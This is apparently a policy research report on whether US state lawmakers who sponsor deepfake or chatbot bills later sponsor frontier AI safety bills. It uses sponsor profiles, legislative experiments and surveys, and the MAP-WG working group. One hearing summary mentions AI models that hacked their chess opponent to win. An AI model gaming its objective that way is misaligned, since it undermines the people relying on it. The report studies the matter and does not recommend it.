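Josh Becker's record fits the learning view better than anyone else's in the table. He led SB 362, the 2023 law on data brokers that Wiener co-authored, and proposed a working group on AI the same year. He followed with SB 942, which requires large generative AI companies to offer a tool for detecting content made with their products. Pluribus News called it the first law of its kind in the country. In October 2026 he announced a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

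SB 942 is also much better practice for a frontier bill than a deepfake law that lets victims sue, because it puts a duty on companies that provide models, including some frontier developers. A senator who had negotiated that duty would know something about what these companies can build and what they will resist.

But the order of Becker's bills may be misleading, as Bores's filing dates were until he described his drafts. Becker represents part of Silicon Valley, so he could have been hearing about catastrophic risk all along. He also announced the bill after the Hugging Face incident and the rush of proposals in Congress. Learning, his district and these events could each explain the bill, and we can't tell from his record which of them mattered.

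Becker's explanation to KALW was about the technology. "We don't always know why it does what it does," he said, and he asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. He called AI an "existential risk" and was hosting a two-day forum with experts on safety research. KALW does not quote him on content labels or data brokers.

Becker's place in the table is also provisional. According to KALW's headline, he is about to introduce the bill, but according to the text, he already has. The headline is probably right, because the legislature had finished its regular session in August. He has not yet defended the bill in committee or negotiated over it with a governor, the work that makes sponsorship a useful sign of commitment.

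### Sarah Lightner

Sarah Lightner, a Republican from Springport, Michigan, had no technical training and had sponsored no known AI bills before she introduced HB 4668 on June 24, 2025. She worked as a criminal-defence paralegal from 2004 to 2015, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Manual 2021-2022* (2021). She and her husband run a small crop farm, and she was a county commissioner before she entered the House, according to *Spotlight On Representative Sarah Lightner* (Gullett, 2026).

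Sarah Lightner's earlier bills are mostly about courts, public defenders, sentencing and property tax, according to MichiganVotes' *Rep. Sarah Lightner (R-45)*. The closest to technology were two 2022 bills, listed on the same page, on remote signatures for wills and notarised documents. LegiPlex's *Sarah Lightner 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists her privacy bill for judges, HB 4397, alongside bills on juvenile justice and a transfer of state land.

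Lightner did introduce a present-harm bill, HB 4667, but on the same day as her frontier bill, HB 4668. HB 4667 would make it a felony with a mandatory eight-year sentence to develop, possess or use an AI system with intent to commit a crime. Lightner's example was a grandmother who pays a scammer thousands of dollars because the voice on the phone sounds like her granddaughter. Nichols (2025) compares the bill to Michigan's felony firearm law, which adds a penalty when someone commits a felony with a gun. Lightner knew criminal law best and was applying it to a technology she had not legislated on before.

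The House Judiciary Committee heard both bills the next day. By Nichols's account, Lightner briefly outlined the crime bill, and two outside experts argued for the frontier bill. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment described models that hacked their opponent to win at chess, and said this would be "much less funny" with healthcare or industrial controls. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project wanted to require the safety protocols that the largest companies already followed voluntarily, before competition tempted those companies to cut corners. Doris's group also helped with the California and Illinois laws.

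Lightner's background doesn't explain why she sponsored a frontier bill, but her position as chair of the Judiciary Committee might. She probably didn't draft HB 4668 from scratch, since Botero and Zweifel-Keegan find it close to the original version of New York's RAISE Act, with an outside auditor added. An advocacy group with a draft might well prefer a chair who can schedule a hearing to a member who has passed a deepfake law, and Lightner's bill got a hearing within a day. This is an inference, since neither Nichols nor MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* reports who approached whom.

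At the same hearing, Representative Kelly Breen objected that an eight-year felony "for any crime" could catch someone who used AI for a prank call. "This is a starting point," Lightner replied, according to MIRS. Sponsors are supposed to learn from such objections on a first AI bill and apply the lesson to a second, but Lightner's frontier bill was already before the committee when she heard this one.

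HB 4668 has made little progress outside that committee. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) records that Judiciary approved it without changes on September 10, 2025. The House then sent it to the Communications and Technology Committee and, a week later, to Regulatory Reform. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) dates the bill's latest action to March 19, 2026, when it went back to Communications and Technology. Press reports differ on the bill's damage threshold. Nichols gives $100 million and MIRS gives $1 billion, which is more likely if the bill follows RAISE.

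Wiener and Lightner, the two sponsors known to have led no earlier AI bill, have almost nothing else in common. Wiener represents San Francisco and had friends at the labs, while Lightner represents parts of three counties in southern Michigan. A technical degree or a district full of AI researchers can't explain why both sponsored frontier bills. Advocates could have influenced both, since people worried about catastrophe spoke to Wiener before his first bill and testified for Lightner's.

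### Party

Seven of the nine named sponsors are Democrats, and the lead sponsors of the three frontier bills that governors have signed are all Democrats. Of the two Republicans' bills, Lightner's is in committee and Fiefia withdrew his. No state bill in the table is known to have a Democratic lead sponsor in one chamber and a Republican lead sponsor in the other.

AI laws in general look only slightly more bipartisan. Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31% of those enacted in 2026 by July 1. Most of these laws were bipartisan only because of their co-sponsors. Counting primary sponsors alone, the shares were 11% and 7%, and the 7% is about eight of the 109 laws enacted in the first half of 2026. These figures cover only bills that passed, which may have attracted more bipartisan support than those that failed.

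Republicans are willing to regulate AI. According to Brennen, eight states under full Republican control (the governorship and both chambers) and six under full Democratic control enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of 2026. But he says "blue states" are slowly advancing frontier regulation.

Pressure from Washington could explain part of that difference. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws but named child safety as a subject the federal government should leave to the states. A Republican who passes a chatbot law and then declines to sponsor a frontier bill could therefore seem focused on consumer harms when she is avoiding conflict with the White House. Brennen is cautious about how much the order changed and notes that child safety would have attracted attention anyway. Any comparison of sponsors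 would still have to account for party.

### Why the share of frontier sponsors is the wrong number

A table of frontier sponsors shows what share of them had first led a present-harm bill. Testing the learning view requires comparing the share of present-harm sponsors who later led a frontier bill with the same share among lawmakers who never worked on present harms. The two approaches can give very different figures. The numbers below are invented, except for the country's total of about 7,400 state legislators.

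Suppose 600 of the 7,400 lawmakers led a present-harm bill, and 14 of those 600 later led a frontier bill. Of the other 6,800, six led a frontier bill. Then 14 of the 20 frontier sponsors, or 70%, began with present harms. The share who led a frontier bill is 2.3% among lawmakers with an earlier present-harm bill and 0.09% among those without, a ratio of about 26. At first, both comparisons seem to strongly support the learning view.

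Now suppose that all 20 came from a group of 800 technology-minded members, 560 of whom had led a present-harm bill.

| Invented example | Led a present-harm bill | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-minded members | 14 of 560 (2.5%) | 6 of 240 (2.5%) |
| Everyone else | 0 of 40 | 0 of 6,560 |
| All legislators | 14 of 600 (2.3%) | 6 of 6,800 (0.09%) |

Within the group of 800, an earlier bill makes no difference. The ratio of 26 is entirely the result of selection.

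The 70% has the same explanation. Of the 800 technology-minded members, 560 had an earlier bill, which is the same share, so the frontier sponsors were typical of the group they came from. The real figure of three in six needs to be compared with the share of similar lawmakers who have led an AI bill on present harms. The table would be some evidence of learning if that share were only a tenth, but no evidence if it were half.

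Even if sponsoring present-harm bills has a large effect, most sponsors may never lead a frontier bill. In the example, 586 of the 600 present-harm sponsors never did, so an advocate would be wrong to expect a typical deepfake sponsor to take up frontier risk, even if the ratio of 26 did reflect learning.

With so few frontier sponsors, reclassifying a handful can change the conclusion. Suppose a stricter definition of a present-harm bill moved three of the 14 frontier sponsors with an earlier bill into the other column, and no other technology-minded members moved. The rates would become 2.0% with an earlier bill (11 of 557) and 3.7% without (9 of 243), which would look like anchoring. Moving three sponsors the other way would give 3.0% (17 of 563) and 1.3% (3 of 237), which would look like learning. In the real table, which has only six sponsors, the choice between a strict and a generous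 definition moves three of them.

Present-harm bills also tend to come first because frontier bills are newer. By late 2024, more than half the states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections or pornography, Pluribus News reports. Frontier bills hardly existed before Wiener published his outline in September 2023, so for most of this period a lawmaker who would go on to lead both kinds had few chances to start with a frontier bill. Prolific lawmakers are also more likely to have an earlier bill on almost any subject, so an earlier deepfake bill would not have been very surprising from someone with a record as long as Wiener's.

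One way to account for the timing of bills is to check whether lawmakers also move from frontier bills to present harms. Bores filed a bill on AI companions and children after RAISE had become law, and Didech has talked about medical care and education. If lawmakers move in both directions about equally readily, a general interest in AI would explain the pattern better than training on easier subjects.

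### Following sponsors across sessions

The published counts mostly track bills rather than the lawmakers who sponsor them. IAPP's tracker records what each bill would require of developers but doesn't name sponsors. Future of Privacy Forum sorts a year's bills by subject. Brennen counts sponsors by party in 2025 and 2026, but those figures don't show whether any lawmakers appear in both years.

Legislatures publish sponsors' names, so a researcher could build a better comparison from public records. The researcher would list everyone who led an AI or privacy bill in, for example, 2023 and 2024, and match each of them with a colleague from the same party, chamber and committee who had similar training but led no such bill. The researcher would then count the frontier bills each group led through 2028, including those that failed. Matching on committee matters because a seat on a technology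 committee could lead a lawmaker to sponsor both kinds of bill.

A title search could miss bills whose subject changed, such as SB 315 and Wiener's SB 294, so the researcher would also have to read old versions of the bills.

The chatbot laws of 2026 allow a simpler test. Brennen counts 14 enacted by July 1, in states run by each party, and most of their sponsors have presumably not led a frontier bill yet. If they learned something useful from that work, they should lead frontier bills in 2027 and 2028 more often than colleagues from the same party and committee who led no AI bill. AI lawmakers already knew about frontier bills by 2026, so these sponsors could have chosen either subject first.

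## What experiments and surveys show about how legislators learn

Bill records show what a lawmaker sponsored, but not what she knew about AI beforehand or learned from the work. Political scientists have measured some of this by emailing legislators, briefing them and asking for their opinions. None of the studies below followed a lawmaker from a present-harm bill to a frontier bill, and the academic studies of American legislators use data from 2022 or earlier, before any state had a frontier bill. The studies can still show how legislators take in information about a new subject, and whether what they learn about one bill changes what they do about another.

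### An email experiment on AI policy

In late 2021, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed nearly every state legislative office, more than 7,300 in total. Some emails told a story about AI, others gave expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, according to a summary by Schiff and Schiff.

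Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for state legislators that December. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 offices engaged in the control group, about 128 would engage in a group of the same size that received expert information, and about 134 in one that received stories. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, even on a technical subject.

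A click shows curiosity at most, and it may have been an aide's. The experiment didn't measure what lawmakers knew afterwards or which bills they later filed. But it suggests that lawmakers with no AI record will look at material on AI if someone sends it, so advocates needn't approach only those who have already passed a deepfake law.

The ethical emails did no better or worse than the economic ones with legislators in either party. This is mildly surprising if identifiable victims influence lawmakers as strongly as the anchoring view implies, because Williams was such a victim. But none of the emails was about catastrophic risk, so the experiment can't show whether legislators would have paid as much attention to an email about an engineered virus.

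### Why experienced states responded less

Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy. This seems to count against the learning view, because if a first AI bill made lawmakers want to know more, engagement should have been higher in states that had already passed one.

Schiff and Schiff measured experience by state, but even in a state with an AI law, most legislators had never led an AI bill. Suppose that 10 of 100 offices respond in a state with no AI law. In a state with a law, five of 100 offices worked on it, and two of those five respond, along with six of the other 95. The second state has fewer responses, eight against ten, even though its experienced offices responded four times as often as offices in the first state. The published result is compatible with this invented example, but also with the opposite pattern, in which the experienced offices ignored the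 email.

Several things could make a state with AI experience respond less:

- Its legislators may already have had the information, from their own hearings or a task force.
- They may have been tired of the subject.
- They may have made up their minds, which would fit anchoring.
- They may have left AI to one or two specialists, as Krehbiel's theory of legislatures would predict.

A study of state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 makes fatigue a less likely explanation. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues found that a legislature was more likely to introduce AI bills in a given year if its state had already adopted an AI policy. The likelihood also rose with the number of AI bills previously introduced there. Both results held after controlling for the size of the state's economy, unemployment and party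 control. States with AI experience therefore seem to have been less interested in emails about AI but more active in writing AI bills. Since legislators tired of the subject would be unlikely to keep filing bills on it, it is more likely that they had better sources than a think tank's email.

This modestly supports the learning view, but only at the state level. The later bills could have come from the same sponsors, from colleagues who copied them, or from a local industry that already wanted AI laws. Almost all of these bills were about present harms or economic development, so they show states continuing with familiar subjects rather than moving on to frontier risk.

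### What legislators said in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 the same two researchers and a colleague sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The sample resembled all state legislators in sex, chamber and length of service, but it was 65% Republican, compared with 54% of legislators overall. Nobody from California or Texas took part. People who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, which comparing ages and parties wouldn't reveal.

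Most of the respondents wanted government to act:

| View | Democrats | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be carefully managed | — | — | 96% |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 73% |
| Start regulating now instead of waiting | — | — | 65% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% | 64% |
| Would support required risk assessments for some AI products | — | — | 45% |
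| Prefer formal regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% | — |

A dash means Jacobson and colleagues give no figure in the text, though they report no significant party difference on starting now or on risk assessments.

Risk assessments, at 45%, were the second most popular kind of law after privacy, and the closest of these to frontier policy, since frontier laws also make developers assess risks. But the question concerned "certain AI products", and the survey's opening definition of AI mentioned spam filters, self-driving cars and social media. The list of possible laws included deepfakes, facial recognition, hiring and privacy, but nothing about catastrophe. Legislators who chose risk assessments were very likely thinking of present harms.

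The questionnaire came close to addressing this report's question. Jacobson and colleagues asked respondents how much they had heard about AI, how involved they had been in AI policy, whether they had ever proposed or sponsored an AI bill, and how AI compared in priority with subjects such as healthcare and education. The researchers don't report those answers, or compare the views of sponsors with those of other respondents. With 129 respondents, only a handful can have sponsored an AI bill, so that comparison would have been unreliable anyway.

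One survey result fits the view that the same general disposition leads legislators to sponsor both kinds of bill. The researchers looked for the dimensions that best explained how 91 respondents answered a set of 12 questions. The first dimension, which ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, accounted for 54% of the variation. Legislators' positions on it had little to do with party. If legislators differ mainly in how much they want to regulate AI in general, those who want it most would tend to sponsor whatever AI bill was on offer, whether on deepfakes in 2023 or frontier models in 2026. The survey can't establish this, because working on a bill could itself have shaped a legislator's attitude.

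Actual votes were more partisan than these opinions. Parinandi and colleagues collected over 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for AI bills that protect consumers, while votes on bills to promote the industry showed no clear pattern by party or ideology. Party divisions also grew faster on AI votes than on other subjects over the period. A Democrat may therefore have a present-harm bill on her record before a frontier bill because of her party and the date, neither of which involves learning.

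### Choosing where AI belongs

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. From hearings, speeches and votes, they found that supporters had some freedom to decide what kind of problem AI was, which they call "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of people, habits and favoured solutions that surround a subject such as insurance or criminal justice. AI touches many subjects and had no subsystem of its own, so a sponsor could place a bill in whichever subsystem gave it the best chance. Subsystem shopping differs from choosing a friendly committee, because the same committee can hear a bill as a matter of policing or privacy.

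Idaho's law on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial shows how this worked. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first argued that the scores could be racially biased. When colleagues denied any bias, he argued for transparency instead, saying that at a minimum "we need to see inside the black box". A civil-liberties witness then described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and some members who had opposed the bill became interested. The legislature dropped the requirement to prove the tools free of bias and passed the rest unanimously.

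Those members seem to have learned about AI in one field from its failure in another, which is a small example of the transfer that the learning view depends on. But this happened within one debate, and both cases involved a state agency using software on people who were already complaining.

Colorado offers some evidence against anchoring. In 2021 its legislature regulated the use of AI in insurance pricing, and every Republican opposed the bill. A year later it restricted facial recognition in schools and by the police, and some Republicans voted yes, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this partly to the combination of schools with policing and partly to the six academics who testified in favour. The fight over AI and discrimination in insurance did not determine how these members saw the next AI bill. However, they were voting on the bills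 rather than sponsoring them, so the case is weak evidence of where a committed sponsor would put her effort.

Chaney's move from bias to transparency is another reason not to infer a sponsor's beliefs from how she frames a bill. To detect anchoring, researchers would need to ask sponsors what they think, preferably in private.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail payments, was central to drafting the Idaho bill. Risk scores threatened its members' business because judges might use them to release more people without bail. Chaney spoke with feeling about what people had come to accept from technology, so he may have been interested in the issue himself. But a lawmaker can evidently have an AI law to her name because an industry wanted protection from a competitor, and an advocate could infer very little from such a law about whether she would take up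 frontier risk.

### What a short briefing can change

The best evidence on how legislators learn comes from research unrelated to AI. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment inside a state legislature, where Zelizer worked for a caucus concerned with military veterans. In a Niskanen Center interview, *policymakers follow informed expertise*, he says the state was in the South but does not name it. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), gives a fuller account.

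In one experiment, a researcher prepared briefings on 16 veterans' bills and randomly picked four for each of 76 legislators. He met nearly all the legislators in person and explained what problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. Because the bills were assigned at random, any difference in legislators' support should be due to the briefings. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on, compared with 8.1% of the others, an increase of more than 60%.

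Legislators also seem to have used the information in the briefings. One bill contained a drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Briefed legislators were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than colleagues who weren't briefed, even though its sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

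The briefings mostly worked on legislators who already tended to support the bill's sponsor, and made hardly any difference to those who had little in common with the sponsor. If frontier bills are similar, information would help a lawmaker who is already inclined to act, but it wouldn't convert a sceptic such as Lofgren in 2024. Learning and selection could then both matter, because knowledge would determine which lawmakers act among those whose prior views make them open to a bill.

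#### Whether the effect spread

Zelizer ran a second experiment the next year with 81 legislators and 16 more bills, and this time also looked at legislators who shared an office suite with someone he had briefed. The table combines both years. It shows how many percentage points the chance of co-sponsoring a bill changed, compared with cases where neither the legislator nor an officemate had been briefed on it.

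| Who had the briefing | All bills | Bills that died in committee | Bills that reached the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | +4.5 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| An officemate only | +3.5 | +0.3 | +8.6 |
| Both | +11.8 | +9.5 | +13.9 |

Having a briefed colleague had almost 80% as much effect on legislators as being briefed themselves, but only for bills that reached the floor. Legislators apparently asked their officemates about a bill only when they had to vote on it. Zelizer can't tell whether they passed on facts or simply copied each other.

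If this holds for AI, a deepfake sponsor's knowledge could help a frontier bill even if she never sponsors one, because colleagues who have to vote on it will ask her about it. A count of frontier sponsors would miss that benefit. The same pattern suggests that knowledge spreads best late in a bill's life, after someone else has sponsored it.

In the second experiment, a representative of a veterans' interest group briefed some legislators in place of the caucus staffer. Zelizer calls this version "minimally effective". That result is in some tension with the frontier bills described earlier, since advocacy groups helped with most of them. Perhaps legislators discount one meeting with a lobbyist but respond to months of help with a draft. The advocate's visits were also only a small part of the experiment.

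#### Whether it carried over or lasted

Zelizer found no evidence that learning about one bill makes a legislator more likely to support another, the effect that matters most for the learning view. Briefing a legislator on one veterans' bill did not noticeably change her support for the others. Those bills all concerned the same group of people and often the same state agency, so they had much more in common than a deepfake bill and a frontier AI safety bill do.

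That is the strongest experimental evidence against the learning view, but it isn't very strong. A sponsor spends months on a bill and has to answer for it, while these legislators had one meeting about four bills. The briefings also covered the details of each bill rather than veterans' policy in general. Someone who had drafted one of the bills might well have remembered more and applied it elsewhere.

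The experiments also could not show whether the effects lasted, because they measured only support for the briefed bills in that session. An earlier change in the same legislature suggests the effects might fade. The legislature closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a reorganisation that had nothing to do with veterans. The typical House member co-sponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the two-year term before the closure and 4.7% in the term after. Support for other kinds of bill did not fall in the same way. Zelizer infers that members had relied on the committee for information. If so, what they had already learned from it did not sustain their support for long once the committee was gone. This was not an experiment, though, and some of the members would have changed between terms.

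#### The pull of background

Selection was clear in the same legislature, where veterans held 25 of the 99 House seats but filed 30 of the chamber's 43 veterans' bills. They had served before they filed any bill, so the bills can't have caused their interest in the subject. The same may be true of a computer scientist who files AI bills. A project note by Rutgers (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with scientific or technical degrees often act as trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. Together with the officemate results, this suggests why one member with a technical background, such as Bores, can matter so much to a chamber.

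In Zelizer's third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new members chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings, and those bills gained support. The gain in co-sponsors was largest among members outside the sponsor's party. One-to-one briefings had worked best on members who were already sympathetic, so discussion in a mixed group may reach people a briefing doesn't. This is encouraging for bipartisan networks such as MAP-WG, although the caucus discussed particular bills on which its members would soon have to take a position.

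### Whether present and catastrophic risks compete for attention

Anchoring assumes that concern about one kind of AI risk can crowd out concern about the other. The best test of this involved members of the public, and it mainly tested the opposite direction, which is the one critics of frontier bills often raise when they say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people, who saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

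So people do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide between the two. This weakens the version of anchoring in which a lawmaker who cares about deepfakes has no concern left for pandemics. It also answers part of Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047, at least as it applies to public opinion. But anchoring is supposed to come from months of work with victims and allies, not from a few seconds spent reading a headline. A respondent can also worry about everything at once, while a legislator with three aides has to choose which bills to carry. Issues in a legislature may compete mainly for staff time, which a survey of the public can't measure.

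There is little systematic evidence on what lawmakers think about catastrophic risk. One of the larger records comes from ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), written by a member of its staff, describes meetings with members of the UK's parliaments and reports that few were up to date on AI or its risks. This is consistent with many lawmakers not having come across the argument for catastrophic risk. But the group recorded its own meetings, had no comparison group, and wants lawmakers to support its campaign. The account also can't show whether members with a record on online safety or privacy were more receptive than the rest, which is the comparison most relevant to this report.

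### The missing study

Nobody seems to have measured the same legislators before and after their first AI bill. A researcher could ask legislators who take office in January 2027 what they know about AI, how worried they are about deepfakes and about catastrophe, and whom they would call for advice, then repeat the questions after each session. Some of them would go on to lead present-harm bills. If those sponsors learned more about frontier models than similar colleagues who led no AI bill, that would support the learning view. If their concern about catastrophe fell behind their colleagues' concern, that would support anchoring. If they already stood out in the first interview, before filing anything, selection would be the better explanation.

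Jacobson and colleagues' questionnaire already covers knowledge of AI and past involvement, so it would need only new questions about frontier risk. The response rate is a bigger obstacle, because at 2% a first round would get answers from about 150 of the country's 7,400 state legislators, few of whom would go on to lead an AI bill. Personal access would help a great deal, as almost everyone Zelizer approached agreed to meet him.

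Even this design leaves open why some lawmakers chose to file a bill. An experiment could address that by offering a random half of interested lawmakers help with drafting a deepfake or chatbot bill. Two years later, the researcher would compare how many in each half had led a frontier bill. Frontier bills are too rare for this to work well. The researcher would need about 2,300 lawmakers in each half, together more than 60% of all state legislators, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The offer would also have to lead nearly every lawmaker who received it to sponsor a deepfake or chatbot bill.

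It would be more practical to count how many lawmakers agree to a meeting about a draft frontier bill. If the researcher expected that share to rise from 10% to 20%, about 200 lawmakers in each half of the sample would be enough. Agreeing to a meeting takes much less commitment than leading a bill through two chambers, but the responses would provide a record, missing so far, of which lawmakers say no.

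## Whether the multistate working group led its members to frontier risk

By late 2024, more than 200 state lawmakers belonged to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (MAP-WG), which met regularly to hear experts on AI and compare bills. It gave them much more time on the subject than legislators got in Zelizer's briefing experiments. If learning about AI makes lawmakers more willing to lead frontier bills, there should be some sign of it among the group's members. But Alex Bores is the only known member among the nine frontier sponsors in the earlier table, and he probably didn't get the idea for his bill from the group.

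### From privacy laws to AI

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, helped design the consumer privacy law his state passed in 2022. While working on it, he began talking to Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado state senator who had his own privacy bill. Maroney told a conference covered by IAPP (2023) that legislators get stuck in a "state silo". He wanted to know how other states had got their bills passed and how businesses could comply with them.

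In May 2023 he told a reporter that he planned to convene a group on AI. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September, and by October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group's *Open letter* (2024) dates the members' cooperation to 2022, probably because that includes the earlier talks on privacy.

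The contacts Maroney made over privacy clearly helped him on AI, much as the learning view would predict. But privacy is much closer to the AI subjects he took up first than to frontier risks such as engineered viruses. Laws on personal data and on biased hiring software both concern what companies do with information about people, and both usually give those people notice and a way to object.

Maroney also had a practical reason to cooperate. The technology industry had told lawmakers "loud and clear" that it disliked a patchwork of state laws. He argued that if the states agreed on definitions early, each could still write its own bill and companies could comply more easily.

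### How the group worked

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, organised the meetings. They alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff, according to the forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. All the meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could not report who had said what. Maroney chaired the steering committee that chose the topics and speakers. Its 11 members were seven Democratic lawmakers, three Republican lawmakers and an official from California's privacy agency.

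Maroney said in 2023 that many members had no background in technology. Those with relevant experience, including one who had worked at Microsoft, helped the rest with the harder questions. IAPP called the meetings biweekly and Pluribus News called them bimonthly. An active member could have attended about 30 sessions by the end of 2024 if both meant twice a month, or closer to eight if Pluribus News meant every other month.

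MAP-WG did not endorse bills, but its members borrowed from one another. Maroney wrote his 2024 bill, SB 2, with the group's help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). SB 2 failed in Connecticut but became the model for the discrimination law that Colorado passed that year.

SB 2 introduced the "substantial factor" test for how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before a law on automated decisions applies, and Colorado then adopted it (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024, *U.S. State AI Legislation*). At least seven bills in 2024 also used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system", including bills in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia, which all had lawmakers on the steering committee.

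So the network could help a bill spread from one state to another. Frontier bills also spread, from California to New York and Illinois, but the visible links between those states' bills are Scott Wiener's SB 1047 and advocacy groups such as Encode.

### What members heard about frontier models

The group did not publish minutes, but its public statements were mostly about present harms. In 2023, Maroney named government use of AI, discrimination and election deepfakes as lawmakers' priorities. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) said the group covered AI and related subjects such as privacy, enforcement, workforce development and nonconsensual intimate images. Maroney told Pluribus News that month that he was particularly concerned about discrimination by large language models, and cited a study of mortgage applications in which Black applicants did worse than white applicants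 with identical finances.

One session is on record because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, announced it. In January 2025 an EPIC lawyer spoke to MAP-WG about algorithmic discrimination. According to EPIC (2025), the working group had asked her to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills. She urged members to use broad definitions and let individuals sue.

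The open letter, dated December 12, 2024, comes closer to frontier risk, but only in passing. Its authors mentioned "loss of control" and damage to critical infrastructure in a list of the public's worries, along with deepfakes and AI's use of electricity and water. They also listed three beliefs that united them:

- strong consumer privacy laws should be the basis of state AI policy;
- people have a right to know when AI is making an important decision about them;
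- humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

Only the third could easily support a frontier bill, and it would apply just as well to software that approves loans. The letter did not mention SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed less than three months earlier, possibly because the letter listed bills that had become law.

The Forum's September 2024 report covered frontier models. Rice and colleagues based it partly on their work with lawmakers, including the working group. Most of it concerns regulating AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and healthcare, which they found was the most common approach in the states. Near the end, they described SB 1047 and the main objections to it, including that computing power is a poor measure of risk.

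A member who read that far would have learned what a frontier bill was and why people opposed it, but less about the danger, which the paper described only as misuse and "unintended consequences". The paper also relayed the criticism that these thresholds focus on speculative risks rather than ones supported by evidence, such as bias. Zoe Lofgren wrote something similar when she opposed SB 1047.

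According to the public record, MAP-WG taught its members a good deal about discrimination law and briefly introduced them to frontier policy. Its closed sessions may have covered frontier policy in more depth.

### Why the Forum withdrew

On February 25, 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum announced that it would stop supporting the group. The Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, blamed inaccurate claims by opponents of state AI laws. Judging by his reply, they seem to have alleged that the Forum was partisan, that it was importing European regulation, that federal grants paid for the group, and that the Forum was involved in a Texas AI bill. Polonetsky denied all of this, according to the Forum, and pointed out that the Texas bill's Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had worked on it with a conservative think tank. He wrote that he was withdrawing support so that misperceptions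 about the group would not harm the Forum's wider work.

The charge of European influence has some basis. The Forum itself says that almost all the bills on automated decisions used language inspired by the European Union's data protection law, which covers decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". But Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut had already used similar language in their privacy laws, and a bill can borrow it without adopting the whole European system. Rice and colleagues found that most bills left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.

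Other critics objected to state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing them. U.S. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, supported the ban because he thought a "hodgepodge" of rules across the country would be bad, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. Members of MAP-WG were preparing another open letter against it. Maryland state Senator Katie Fry Hester, who was on the steering committee, replied that states should be "laboratories of innovation" and that hundreds of state legislators in both parties agreed on general principles. Virginia Delegate Michelle Maldonado thought ten years was far too long for a technology that changes this fast.

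Maroney answered the complaint about a patchwork by saying that the states were already agreeing on definitions, but they agreed less than he had hoped. Colorado's 2024 law used the term "substantial factor" and covered systems "capable of altering" an important decision. Connecticut's 2026 law uses the same term, but only for output that "meaningfully alters" a decision about employment, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains. Even so, the two states have moved in the same direction, and both now rely mainly on notice.

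The members' campaign against the ban on enforcing state AI laws could have helped frontier safety even if they never discussed the subject. The ban would presumably have covered New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

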